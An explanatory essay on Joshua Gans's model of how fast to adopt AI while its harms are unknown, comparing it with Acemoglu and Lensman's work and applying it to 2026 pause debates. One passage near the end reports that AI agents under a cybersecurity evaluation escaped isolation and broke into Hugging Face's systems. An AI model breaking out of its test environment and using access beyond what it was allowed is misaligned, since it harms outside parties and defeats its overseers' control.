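# Joshua Gans's model of how fast to adopt AI while its harms are still unknown

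## The question, and the economic case for waiting

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) uses a theoretical economic model to examine whether society should slow its adoption of AI until it understands the harms AI may cause. He concludes that if people can discover those harms only by using AI in the real world, the need to learn about them is usually a reason to adopt sooner. If researchers can find the harms through testing, or if they emerge over time, that reason disappears, and there may be good reason to wait when adoption is hard to undo.

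The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* prompted Gans's paper. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures. The prominent signatories it lists include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the writer Yuval Noah Harari and Daron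 Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whose model of AI adoption Gans set out to answer.

The letter concerned the training of new models. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or to stop using systems already on the market. Gans nevertheless read the letter as a call to pause adoption, which is the subject of his model. Laboratories could stop training larger models while businesses went on adopting existing ones. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an essay for general readers, Gans (2024) remarked that no discernible pause had followed the letter.

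Gans had in mind mostly familiar harms, such as job losses from automation, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. He set aside fears of catastrophe, which he noted mainly concern artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities well beyond those of the AI he was writing about.

Gans is an economist who holds a chair at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. Melbourne Business School's profile page, *Joshua Gans*, lists his books on AI. The best known is *Prediction Machines* (2018), written with Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb. In the adoption paper, Gans likewise describes present-day AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper and better. He also has financial interests in the field. In the disclosure attached to the working paper, he reports book royalties, paid speaking and consulting, a paid post as chief economist of the Creative Destruction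 Lab (a Toronto programme for young companies), and equity in a number of startups. A later disclosure on the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) website adds that he co-founded a company, All Day TA. Readers may fairly keep these interests in mind when Gans judges how large AI's benefits are, though they matter less for the mathematics, which anyone can check.

The NBER, an American organisation that circulates economists' work before journals publish it, issued the paper as working paper 32105 in February 2024. Gans presented it in Brussels on 4 April at a panel meeting of the journal *Economic Policy* (2024), where his Toronto colleague Alberto Galasso was the discussant. The journal published the final version, Gans (2025), in volume 40, pages 199–219.

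### The ideas behind the argument

Economists often approach a question like this by imagining a social planner who chooses what is best for society as a whole. This lets them work out what a good outcome would look like before they ask whether firms would reach it on their own and, if not, what a government might do.

The planner does not know at the start whether AI is harmful, so she assigns a probability to its being harmful, called the prior, and revises it as time passes. Suppose the prior is 20%, and a harmful technology has a 50% chance of being found harmful within a year. Of 100 technologies that look alike to her, 20 are harmful and 80 are not. After a year, 10 of the harmful ones have been found out. If hers is not among them, it is one of the remaining 90, of which 10 are harmful, so her probability falls to about 11%. Economists sum this up as "no news is good news". Her probability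 falls more if harm was more likely to be discovered during the year, and does not fall at all if discovery was impossible.

She also discounts the future, giving a gain or loss less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of 4% a year, 104 units next year count as much as 100 now.

Waiting to adopt a technology is valuable when adoption cannot be reversed. Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 1 a year for ten years, but there is a 20% chance that it also does damage of 3 a year, for a net loss of 2. Its expected gain in any one year is 1 minus 0.6, or 0.4, so it is worth having on average. Suppose also that a planner will learn after one year whether it is harmful, even if nobody uses it. If she can withdraw the technology, she should adopt it at once and drop it on bad news, because waiting would give up the first year's expected gain of 0.4 for nothing. If she cannot withdraw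 it, adopting early exposes her to a 20% chance of losing 2 in each of the nine remaining years, an expected loss of 3.6 (ignoring discounting). She does better to give up the 0.4 and wait. This precautionary motive does not depend on a dislike of risk, since the planner in the example is risk-neutral and cares only about the average outcome.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, both economists at MIT, built a full model on this motive in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In July 2023, four months after the open letter, they had circulated a working paper in which they thanked Gans for comments. They wrote that there was little economic analysis of whether slowing a promising technology ever makes sense, and offered theirs as a first attempt.

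Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy of many sectors that all start with an old technology. Each can switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster comes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage each year afterwards, in proportion to the technology's quality, because a more capable system does more harm when misused. The planner would then like to return those sectors to the old technology, but some cannot switch back. In schools, for example, they suggest it may be impossible to stop pupils using language models such as ChatGPT once they have started, even if this proves bad for learning.

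The planner switches a sector to the new technology when the extra output this would bring this year exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back if the disaster strikes. That expected loss is the chance that the disaster strikes in the coming year, times the chance that the sector then cannot switch back, times the present value of everything it would lose, which includes both the forgone output of the old technology and the net damage from the new.

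As long as no disaster arrives, the planner's belief that one is coming falls, and the expected loss falls with it. Meanwhile, the quality gap between the technologies widens. Sectors with little potential for damage therefore adopt first and more dangerous ones follow, so adoption is gradual. It also tends to accelerate, because expected damage is the planner's belief multiplied by the damage a sector could do. When the belief drops from 4% to 2%, the damage she can tolerate roughly doubles.

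In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of a disaster at 20% and assumed that, if one is coming, it arrives in 20 years on average. Half of the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, and damage ranges across sectors from one to five times the sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, and the two technologies start at equal quality. They tried growth rates of 2.6% and 3.8% for the new technology. Full adoption takes about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. With the same parameters, their formula gives the path to full adoption, provided no disaster has yet occurred.

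| Years without a disaster | Belief that one will come | Sectors switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The right-hand column shows, surprisingly, that the planner starts adopting the better technology slightly earlier but then spreads it more slowly. The reason can be seen in a sector where damage would be twice output, with its output under the old technology set at 100 a year at the time of the decision. With growth of 2.6%, after 30 years without a disaster, the new technology would add about 20 a year. The chance that the disaster strikes in the next year and traps the sector is about 0.13%, and the loss in that event has a present value of roughly 13,500, so the expected loss is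 about 18. The gain is larger, so the planner switches. (Ten years earlier the gain was 13 and the expected loss 27, so she waited.) With growth of 3.8%, the new technology would add 72 a year by the thirtieth year, but the loss from being trapped would be about 90,800 and the expected loss about 120, so she keeps waiting.

Faster growth increases the loss in two ways. It makes the damage worse in every later year, because damage grows with the technology's quality, and it gives distant years more weight in the total. Discounted at 4%, a loss that grows at 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times its current annual size; at 3.8% growth, the multiple is 500. The same arithmetic applies to the benefits. Most of the value of a fast-growing technology lies far ahead, so the planner loses little by starting a few years late. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption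 at any given date falls towards zero.

That result depends on the damage being large. Acemoglu and Lensman found that if the new technology's productivity would outweigh its harm even after a disaster, faster growth speeds up adoption, as one would expect, though the planner still adopts it gradually.

The direction of the argument is more reliable than the figures of 40 and 60 years, which shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The two growth rates come from a range projected by the consultancy McKinsey. For the initial probability, Acemoglu and Lensman started from a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10%, then doubled that figure to allow for lesser harms. The range of damage is their own assumption. The faster growth rate is also very close to the discount rate, so small changes in either greatly change the result. Acemoglu and Lensman stressed how uncertain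 the parameters are.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms would adopt AI faster than the planner, because a firm counts only the part of the damage that falls on itself. Firms might also adopt in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so one of the most dangerous uses could be among the first. A tax on use, set for each sector at the difference between the expected damage to society and to the firm, would correct both problems, but a regulator would need detailed knowledge to set it. A single tax for all sectors would slow adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also considered a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential for damage choose freely and the rest may not use the technology until a set date.

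All of this depends on how the planner learns. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the disaster, if there is to be one, is equally likely to arrive in any given year however many sectors use the new technology, so the planner's belief in it falls at the same pace whether adoption is wide or narrow. In the slower-growth case, no sector switches for about the first 18 years, yet her belief drops from 20% to about 9% over that time. Acemoglu and Lensman made the assumption for simplicity and defended it as reasonable, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology without widespread adoption. Gans accepted the precautionary motive but changed this one assumption, letting the chance of discovering a harm rise with the amount of AI in use.

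## How the model works: learning from use, learning in the lab, and reversibility

Gans's model has two periods. In each, the planner chooses an adoption rate between 0 (no use of AI) and 1 (all possible use), called x1 in the first period and x2 in the second. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b. AI is either harmful or harmless, and if it is harmful, each unit also does damage d. Gans assumes that d is larger than b, so a planner who knew that AI was harmful would not adopt it. (If d were smaller, AI would be worth using even if it were harmful, so discovering the harm would not change her choice.) The planner's prior probability that AI is harmful is µ, and she gives the second period a weight of δ. She is risk-neutral, like the planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

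Gans uses only symbols. For illustration, suppose b is 1, d is 2 and δ is 0.9. These figures are invented and are not estimates for real AI.

If the planner could never learn anything, a unit of adoption would have an expected value of b − µd in each period, or 1 − 2µ with these numbers. She would adopt fully in both periods if µ were at most 0.5, and otherwise not at all. The same threshold separates an optimistic planner from a pessimistic one.

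Learning happens between the two periods. AI can do damage in the first period without anyone noticing, but if it is harmful, there is some chance that a signal of the harm reaches the planner before she chooses x2. When people learn by doing, Gans sets that chance equal to x1. At 30% adoption, a real harm has a 30% chance of coming to light; at full adoption it is certain to. There are no false alarms, so a signal proves that AI is harmful. If no signal arrives, the planner's belief that AI is harmful falls from µ to

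µ(1 − x1) / (1 − µx1).

For example, if µ is 0.6 and she adopts at a rate of 0.5, her belief falls to 43% when no signal arrives. If she adopts nothing, it stays at 60%.

### Learning by doing when adoption is reversible

Suppose first that the planner can withdraw AI if she finds that it is harmful. An optimist then has no reason to hold back, because she expects to gain from using AI and learns more the more she uses it. If µ is 0.3, full adoption has an expected value of 0.4 in the first period. After that she knows whether AI is harmful. There is a 30% chance that she withdraws it and gets nothing, and a 70% chance that she keeps it and gets 1, so the second period is worth 0.63 after discounting. Without learning, it would have been worth 0.36.

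A pessimist expects to lose from adopting AI in the first period, but what she learns can make up for the loss. If µ is 0.6, her expected first-period loss from full adoption is 0.2. There is a 40% chance that AI proves harmless, in which case she can use it without worry in the second period and gain 1. Discounted, that chance is worth 0.36, so full adoption is worth 0.16 overall. If she adopts nothing, she learns nothing, stays just as pessimistic, and ends up with zero. She should therefore adopt AI fully, even though she thinks it is probably harmful.

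The same calculation in symbols gives Gans's Proposition 1. Full adoption is worth b − µd now and δ(1 − µ)b later. The sum is at least zero when

µ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

which is 0.655 in the example. Above that, the planner adopts nothing. The draft that Gans prepared for the Brussels panel, dated January 2024, prints the denominator as d − δb. That must be a slip, because it would put the threshold at 1.73, and even a planner who was certain of harm would then adopt. The plus sign follows from the payoff in his own proof.

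In this version of the model, a small trial is worse for the pessimist than none. With µ at 0.6, she needs to adopt at a rate of at least one third for the absence of a signal to bring her belief down to 0.5. Below that rate she will not use AI in the second period whatever happens, so she gains nothing from the first-period loss. Above it, each further unit of adoption loses her 0.2 in the first period and adds 0.54 in expected second-period value. She breaks even only at a rate of about 0.53 and does best at 1. The result depends on the assumption that full adoption reveals everything, though Gans points out that a pessimist would still adopt if she learned enough to justify continuing when no bad news came.

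### Learning by doing when adoption is irreversible

Now suppose that x2 cannot be lower than x1. Acemoglu and Lensman gave each sector some probability of being unable to switch back, whereas Gans analyzes the fully reversible and fully irreversible cases separately. In the irreversible case, a planner who adopts fully in the first period will find out for certain whether AI is harmful but will be unable to reduce adoption. Learning is useful only for the part of the economy that has not yet adopted AI.

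This can be read off her expected payoff. As long as she would adopt fully in the second period after hearing no bad news, it is

(x1 + δ)(b − µd) + δµx1(1 − x1)(d − b).

The first term is her expected payoff from adopting x1 now and everything later if she learned nothing in between. The second is the value of learning. With probability µx1, AI is harmful and she finds out. She can then keep AI out of the remaining share, 1 − x1, which saves her d − b per unit in the second period. The product x1(1 − x1) is largest when she adopts one half. It is zero if she adopts nothing, because she discovers nothing, or everything, because there is no remaining share to keep AI out of.

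The best rate is therefore one half, adjusted up or down according to how attractive AI looks at the outset:

x1 = 1/2 + (b − µd) / (2δµ(d − b)),

with a maximum of 1. In the example, the planner adopts fully if µ is at most 0.345. At µ = 0.4 she adopts at a rate of 0.78, and at µ = 0.5, where she expects neither a gain nor a loss from AI itself, at exactly 0.5. The precautionary motive thus makes some optimists hold back, though only in part. They still need use in order to learn.

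Being unable to undo adoption lowers the planner's payoff much more than choosing a somewhat wrong rate does. With µ at 0.4, the best irreversible choice is worth 0.40, and adopting everything at once is worth 0.38. If adoption were reversible, she could get 0.74. This fits Gans's call, in his essay for general readers, for institutional and infrastructure reforms that would make AI adoption easier to reverse.

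The January 2024 draft has two problems in Proposition 2, which covers the irreversible case. The first is another slip in a formula. The printed expression for partial adoption gives a rate of 1.17 at µ = 0.4, which is impossible, and 0.61 at µ = 0.5. Maximising the payoff in Gans's proof instead gives the formula above, which agrees with his printed thresholds.

The second problem affects the result itself. According to Proposition 2, a pessimist should adopt at a positive rate as long as µ is below (1 + 2δ)b / ((1 + δ)d + δb), or 0.596 in the example. At that threshold, the absence of a signal would only just persuade her to expand in the second period. For µ below the threshold, the proof finds the best positive rate but does not check whether it is better than adopting nothing.

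The adoption rate the formula gives is sometimes worse than adopting nothing. At µ = 0.57, the formula gives a rate of 0.36. The planner then expects to lose 0.051 in the first period. In the second, she expects to gain 0.067 from the cases where no signal arrives and she expands, and to lose 0.075 from the cases where she discovers harm and cannot withdraw. After discounting, her expected total is −0.058, compared with zero if she adopts nothing.

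The two options are equally good when µ is about 0.545. Above that point, the best rate drops abruptly from 0.41 to 0, so a pessimist should start using AI only if her prior is between 0.5 and 0.545, about half the range that Proposition 2 allows. Gans's qualitative finding that some pessimists should adopt AI to learn about it, even though they can never reverse the decision, still holds in this smaller range. With µ at 0.52, for example, the planner adopts at a rate of 0.46 and expects to lose 0.02 in the first period. If no signal arrives, her belief falls to 37% and she expands to full adoption. Overall, she gains 0.06.

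Starting at 46% is a large experiment, whereas Gans's essay recommended more "small-scale experiments" with AI, to find harms while their damage can still be limited. The two-period model only loosely supports that advice. With δ at 0.9, the lowest positive rate a pessimist would ever choose is about 41%, whatever the benefit and damage, because a smaller trial is too unlikely to find the harm. The advice would be easier to justify if a trial covering 2% of users had much more than a 2% chance of exposing a problem, or if the planner had many periods in which to learn. Gans suggests that with more periods, a pessimist might adopt a little at first and expand only after several rounds without bad news, accepting the early losses in order to learn.

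### Lab learning

So far the planner has had to use AI to learn about it. To represent Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption in the same framework, Gans replaces x1 in the updating rule with a constant λ, the detection rate. If AI is harmful, the planner now finds out before the second period with probability λ, however much people use it. If no harm turns up, the planner's belief falls to µ(1 − λ) / (1 − µλ).

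Despite its name, "lab learning" covers anything that reveals harm without depending on adoption, including the passage of time. Gans thinks it works well where a product behaves in use much as it did in testing, and gives drugs, medical treatments and building codes as examples. He is more doubtful where AI interacts with human behaviour. For instance, the short-term effects of a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a test, while its wider effects on behaviour appear only after release. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his paper for general readers, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

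Matthew Spitzer and Eric Talley drew a similar distinction in 2014, in work on financial regulation that Gans cites. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes a trade-off between learning by doing, which risks scaling up a dangerous technology that nobody can then scale back, and learning by waiting, which delays any gains from the technology. It classes Gans's model as learning by doing and Acemoglu and Lensman's as learning by waiting, and its own model combines the two.

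When adoption is reversible, lab learning does not affect what the planner does in the first period. Her choice of x1 changes neither what she will know later nor what she will be able to do about it, so she looks only at the first period's expected gain. Optimists adopt at once and pessimists wait. Lab learning can still change what she does in the second period. If µ is 0.6 and λ is 0.5, a pessimist's belief falls to 43% when the lab finds nothing, and she then adopts. If λ were below one third, her belief would not fall far enough, and she would never adopt.

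That pessimist's expected payoff is 0.09, less than the 0.16 she could expect under learning by doing. But the comparison depends on how well the lab detects harms. A lab that caught every harm would give her 0.36, because she would learn as much as she would from full adoption without the first-period loss. Gans therefore suggests that policy could usefully aim to raise the detection rate, since lab learning may be the way to learn with the smallest loss.

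When adoption is irreversible, the lab gives the planner a reason to wait. By adopting a unit now she gains an expected b − µd. But there is a probability µλ that the lab will reveal harm before the next period, and she would then be stuck with a loss of d − b that she could have avoided. She adopts only if the gain is at least as large as the discounted expected loss, which means

µ ≤ b / (d + δλ(d − b)).

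With λ at 0.5, the threshold is 0.408, so optimists with priors between 0.408 and 0.5 adopt nothing in the first period, even though they expect AI to do more good than harm. More of them wait when the lab is better, because the threshold falls from 0.5 when the lab can find nothing to 0.345 when it catches every harm.

How much a planner with a prior of 0.45 adopts depends on where the information comes from, even if her beliefs about AI, the benefit, the damage and the irreversibility of adoption stay the same. If lab research will reveal whether AI is harmful, waiting loses her an expected 0.10 in the first period and gains her 0.20, so she adopts nothing. If harm shows only in use, waiting would leave her just as uncertain, so she adopts at a rate of 0.62.

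The best first-period adoption rates in the example are as follows, with λ at 0.5 and the corrections to both propositions included.

| Prior (µ) | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0 |
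| 0.52 | 0 | 1 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### When learning accelerates or delays adoption

Gans summarizes his results in a table of how learning affects first-period adoption. His entries are sorted below by type of planner.

| Source of learning | Is adoption reversible? | Optimistic planner | Pessimistic planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Yes | Accelerate | Accelerate |
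| Learning by doing | No | Delay | Accelerate |
| Lab learning | Yes | Same | Same |
| Lab learning | No | Delay | Same |

Learning "accelerates" adoption if it raises the marginal return to x1 (the planner's expected gain from adopting slightly more in the first period) and "delays" adoption if it lowers that return. Both terms are relative to a planner who cannot learn at all, so "accelerate" does not mean that society should adopt AI faster than it is doing now. A higher marginal return also does not always change what the planner does.

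With learning by doing and reversible adoption, the marginal return rises from b − µd to b − µd + δµ(d − b), because each extra unit of use makes it more likely that she will discover a harm in time to avoid it in the second period. For a pessimist, this holds only once adoption is wide enough that seeing no signal of harm would change her mind. With a prior µ of 0.3, the return rises from 0.40 to 0.67. An optimist would adopt fully even without learning, so learning changes the choice only of pessimists with priors between 0.5 and 0.655.

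If adoption is irreversible, learning by doing leads an optimist who would otherwise adopt AI everywhere to keep it out of part of the economy in case she discovers harm. It may also lead a pessimist who would otherwise adopt none to try some in order to learn. Here too, learning changes actual choices only for some priors. With µ at 0.3, it cuts the marginal return at full adoption from 0.76 to 0.13. This counts as "delay" in Gans's sense, but the planner still adopts fully because the return is positive. Only optimists with priors above 0.345 slow down, and only pessimists with priors below about 0.545 speed up.

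Lab learning leaves the marginal return unchanged when adoption is reversible, since lab research reveals as much whether or not anyone uses AI. When adoption is irreversible, it lowers the return for optimists, and those with priors above 0.408 wait. The entry for pessimists, "same", is correct about their choice, since they adopt nothing with or without a lab. By Gans's own definition, though, many of them belong under "delay", because with λ at 0.5 the lab lowers the marginal return for every prior up to 0.667. At µ = 0.6, for example, the return falls from −0.38 to −0.47. Gans allows for this when he describes adoption as "(weakly) delayed" regardless of beliefs.

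## What the model says about a pause

In Gans's view, a pause helps only if people learn something about AI's harms while it lasts. If the harms show only in use, a pause delays the benefits and leaves policymakers as uncertain as before. In his model, a planner who can learn only from use and adopts no AI in the first period would also adopt none in the second, because her belief about the harms would not have changed. A complete but temporary halt makes sense only if people can learn about the harms in the lab.

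Gans doubts that testing can reveal much about harms to work, education and public information, because it mostly misses what happens once many people have adjusted to a technology. In schools, for example, generative AI may demotivate students by making assessment harder, but over time it may also give them new and more personal ways to learn. A short classroom trial would be more likely to detect the first effect than the second, and could keep a useful tool out of schools.

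Gans's conclusion appears in stronger and milder versions. According to Economic Policy's summary for general readers, policymakers must push forward if nobody can learn during a pause, unless they are "really worried". In the paper, Gans claims only that a pause is not necessarily the cautious choice. In his commentary of June 2024, he accepted that a pause might be advisable, but wanted fears about AI to rest on more than speculation. He also argued that a pause would delay benefits such as better cancer detection, tools for disabled people and self-driving vehicles. The milder versions fit the model better, because even a planner who can learn about harms only by adopting AI should sometimes limit adoption if she cannot undo it.

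### How much a pause would have to reveal

The invented numbers used so far (a benefit of 1, damage of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9) show how good the testing would have to be. Take a pessimist with a prior of 0.6 who can reverse adoption. If full use is certain to reveal any harm, adopting at once is worth 0.16 to her. If she waits and then adopts unless the lab finds harm, there is a 40% chance that AI is harmless and she gains 1, and a 60% × (1 − λ) chance that it is harmful, the lab misses it and she loses 1. After discounting, waiting is worth

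0.9 × (0.6λ − 0.2),

which is more than 0.16 only if the detection rate λ is above about 0.63.

However, full use may not expose a real harm within the period. Suppose that waiting teaches her nothing. She still expects to lose 0.2 in the first period from full use, and what she learns makes up for that loss only if the probability of exposing a real harm is above about 0.70. Otherwise she does better not to adopt at all.

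Both thresholds depend heavily on how pessimistic she is.

| Prior (µ) | Waiting is better if testing detects harm with a probability above | Adopting pays only if full use reveals harm with a probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.97 |

The middle column shows the case where full use reveals every harm, and the right-hand column shows the case where waiting reveals none. In practice, both use and testing probably reveal some. With a prior of 0.6 and a lab good enough to be worth waiting for, the planner should adopt at once only if full use is at least 37 percentage points more likely than the lab to reveal a harm. For example, if the lab would reveal half of all harms, full use would have to reveal at least 87% of them.

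These figures also give the two periods almost equal weight, whereas the open letter of 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months. If people then used AI for ten years, the later period would count about 16 times as much as a six-month pause, at a discount rate of 4% a year. The first period would then matter much less than what the planner learns in it. If adoption is reversible, the required advantage of use over testing falls from 37 percentage points to about 2.

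If adoption is irreversible, the same change strengthens the case for waiting. For example, suppose an optimist puts the probability of harm at 0.4 and a test has only a 10% chance of finding a real harm. Adopting now gains her an expected 0.2 over the six months, but waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.64 later (0.4 × 0.1 × 16), so she waits. If the test finds nothing, her estimate falls only to 0.375 and she waits another six months for the same reason, so the pause could easily last for years.

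### What pause advocates want the time for

The letter asked for a pause in training. Gans's objection is weaker against that kind of pause, because people could have kept using existing models and discovering their harms. The objection still applies to harms that would appear only when people used later, more capable models.

The letter's signatories also wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the pause writing safety protocols. In the model, good protocols would lower the damage d, which can justify a pause even if nobody learns anything. Suppose a one-period pause cut d from 2 to 1.5. For the pessimist with a prior of 0.6, waiting would then be worth 0.09 without any learning. Testing would need to catch harms with a probability of only 0.26, rather than 0.63, for waiting to beat immediate adoption. If the protocols cut d below about 1.37, she should wait even if testing caught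 nothing.

More recent calls for a slowdown also emphasize making AI safer. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They argued that society might need more time to deal with new risks, improve security and oversee the technology properly. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher argued for a treaty that would halt large-scale training, partly to give researchers time to develop safe practices. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants no training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can guarantee their safety. It would also require approval before deployment, which would restrict adoption as well as training.

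Anthropic has taken a small step of this kind on its own. Avery Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend).

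Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applies a test close to Gans's. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people significantly, so studying them for such dangers was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In Gans's terms, the detection rate has risen. Researchers need capable models for this work but do not need the public to adopt them.

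Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, and argued that the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. In Gans's model, by contrast, AI is either harmful or harmless from the start, and the planner can only find out which. If careful work can make harm less likely, a pause may be worthwhile for that reason too. With d at 2, lowering the probability of harm from 0.6 to about 0.41 would justify waiting one period even if the planner learned nothing.

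Amodei wants to slow development but opposes stopping it, and as the head of a leading AI company he has a commercial interest in the matter. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response published by the AI Futures Project, called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years. Gans's model does not represent bargaining with China or work on alignment.

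Many of these advocates fear a catastrophe, which Gans set aside. In his model, a planner who discovers harm withdraws AI and is no worse off from then on than if she had never used it. But if the harm wiped out the second period, nobody would be left to use what was learned, and even a small chance of this can outweigh the value of learning. Suppose that harmful AI, fully adopted, had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe before anyone could react, and that the catastrophe would do harm equal to 30 times the benefit of one period of full use. For the planner with a prior of 0.6, that adds an expected loss of about 0.16 (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.01 × 30), which cancels her gain from adopting in order to learn.

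Lesser harms can also continue after people stop using a technology. In his commentary, Gans recalled leaded petrol, which caused lead poisoning, and the refrigerant Freon, which damaged the ozone layer, before governments banned them. If 15% of the first period's damage continued into the second, the same planner would no longer gain by adopting.

### Evidence from 2026

Employment is one of Gans's main examples of a harm that people can discover only by using AI, yet several years of wide use have not settled whether AI is reducing employment among young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed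 occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. According to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

These studies support half of Gans's premise. Researchers could hardly have measured such effects in a laboratory, and without wide use they would have had no data to disagree about. But the studies also suggest that use can be slow to give a clear answer, which matters because the pessimist in the example needs a 70% chance of discovering harm within the period. (Adoption has not been complete, so the model would not predict certainty either.)

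In the model, a signal of harm is always correct, but a real fall in hiring may have causes other than AI. False alarms would make learning by doing less valuable, because the planner would sometimes withdraw a harmless technology. With a prior of 0.6, adopting would stop being worthwhile if harmless AI had more than a 44% chance of setting off a false alarm, even if full use exposed every real harm.

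Testing can itself cause harm outside the lab. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had taken part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). The evaluation exposed dangerous behaviour without public adoption of the agents, as lab learning should. Amodei noted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that more capable agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe.

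In Gans's model, the only drawback of lab learning is the time it takes. The incident suggests that a planner should subtract any harm the tests do from the value of waiting. A pause in adoption would not have prevented the accident, which happened during a company's own evaluation, but limits on training or stricter rules for testing might have.

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could quickly reverse the release of particular models. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for everyone, and it pointed out that rival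 systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had prompted the order.

Withdrawing two models for less than three weeks is much easier than undoing society's reliance on AI. Customers could switch to other models, and nobody had to redesign a workplace or a school course to work without AI. The adoption rate in Gans's model is the share of all possible AI use, which may hardly fall when one company's best products disappear. The withdrawal therefore provides little evidence about whether the irreversibility that worried Acemoglu and Lensman, such as pupils' dependence on language models, is real.

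### Policies beside or instead of delay

Gans's paper discusses policies that could make either early adoption or delay work better, including improving lab tests. He cites earlier work in which he, Agrawal and Goldfarb argued that a safety assessment before release, like the one for new drugs, might benefit companies as well as the public, because it would assure buyers that a system is safe. Better tests can also strengthen the case for a pause. If a new method raised the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.8, the pessimist with a prior of 0.6 would switch from adopting at once to waiting.

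A second policy is to reduce the damage AI does if it proves harmful. Gans suggests investing in social security and education to help workers who lose their jobs, in trusted sources of information, and in cybersecurity. He also discusses a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for private regulators. Governments would set the results they want, such as a low rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators to achieve them. The regulators would compete with each other, and companies would have to hire one. Gans sees this as a form of insurance, because the expertise to respond would already exist when a harm was discovered.

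To guard against forged historical records, he also suggests that a digital library could store authentic documents with time stamps on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can easily alter. People could then distrust a supposedly pre-2024 document if it lacked a stamp from that time.

Under learning by doing, reducing AI's harm makes AI more attractive but makes learning less valuable, because a planner who discovers the harm in time avoids a smaller loss.

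| | Damage of 2 | Damage of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest prior at which she adopts without learning | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Highest prior at which she adopts with learning | 0.655 | 0.792 |
| Part due to learning | 0.155 | 0.125 |

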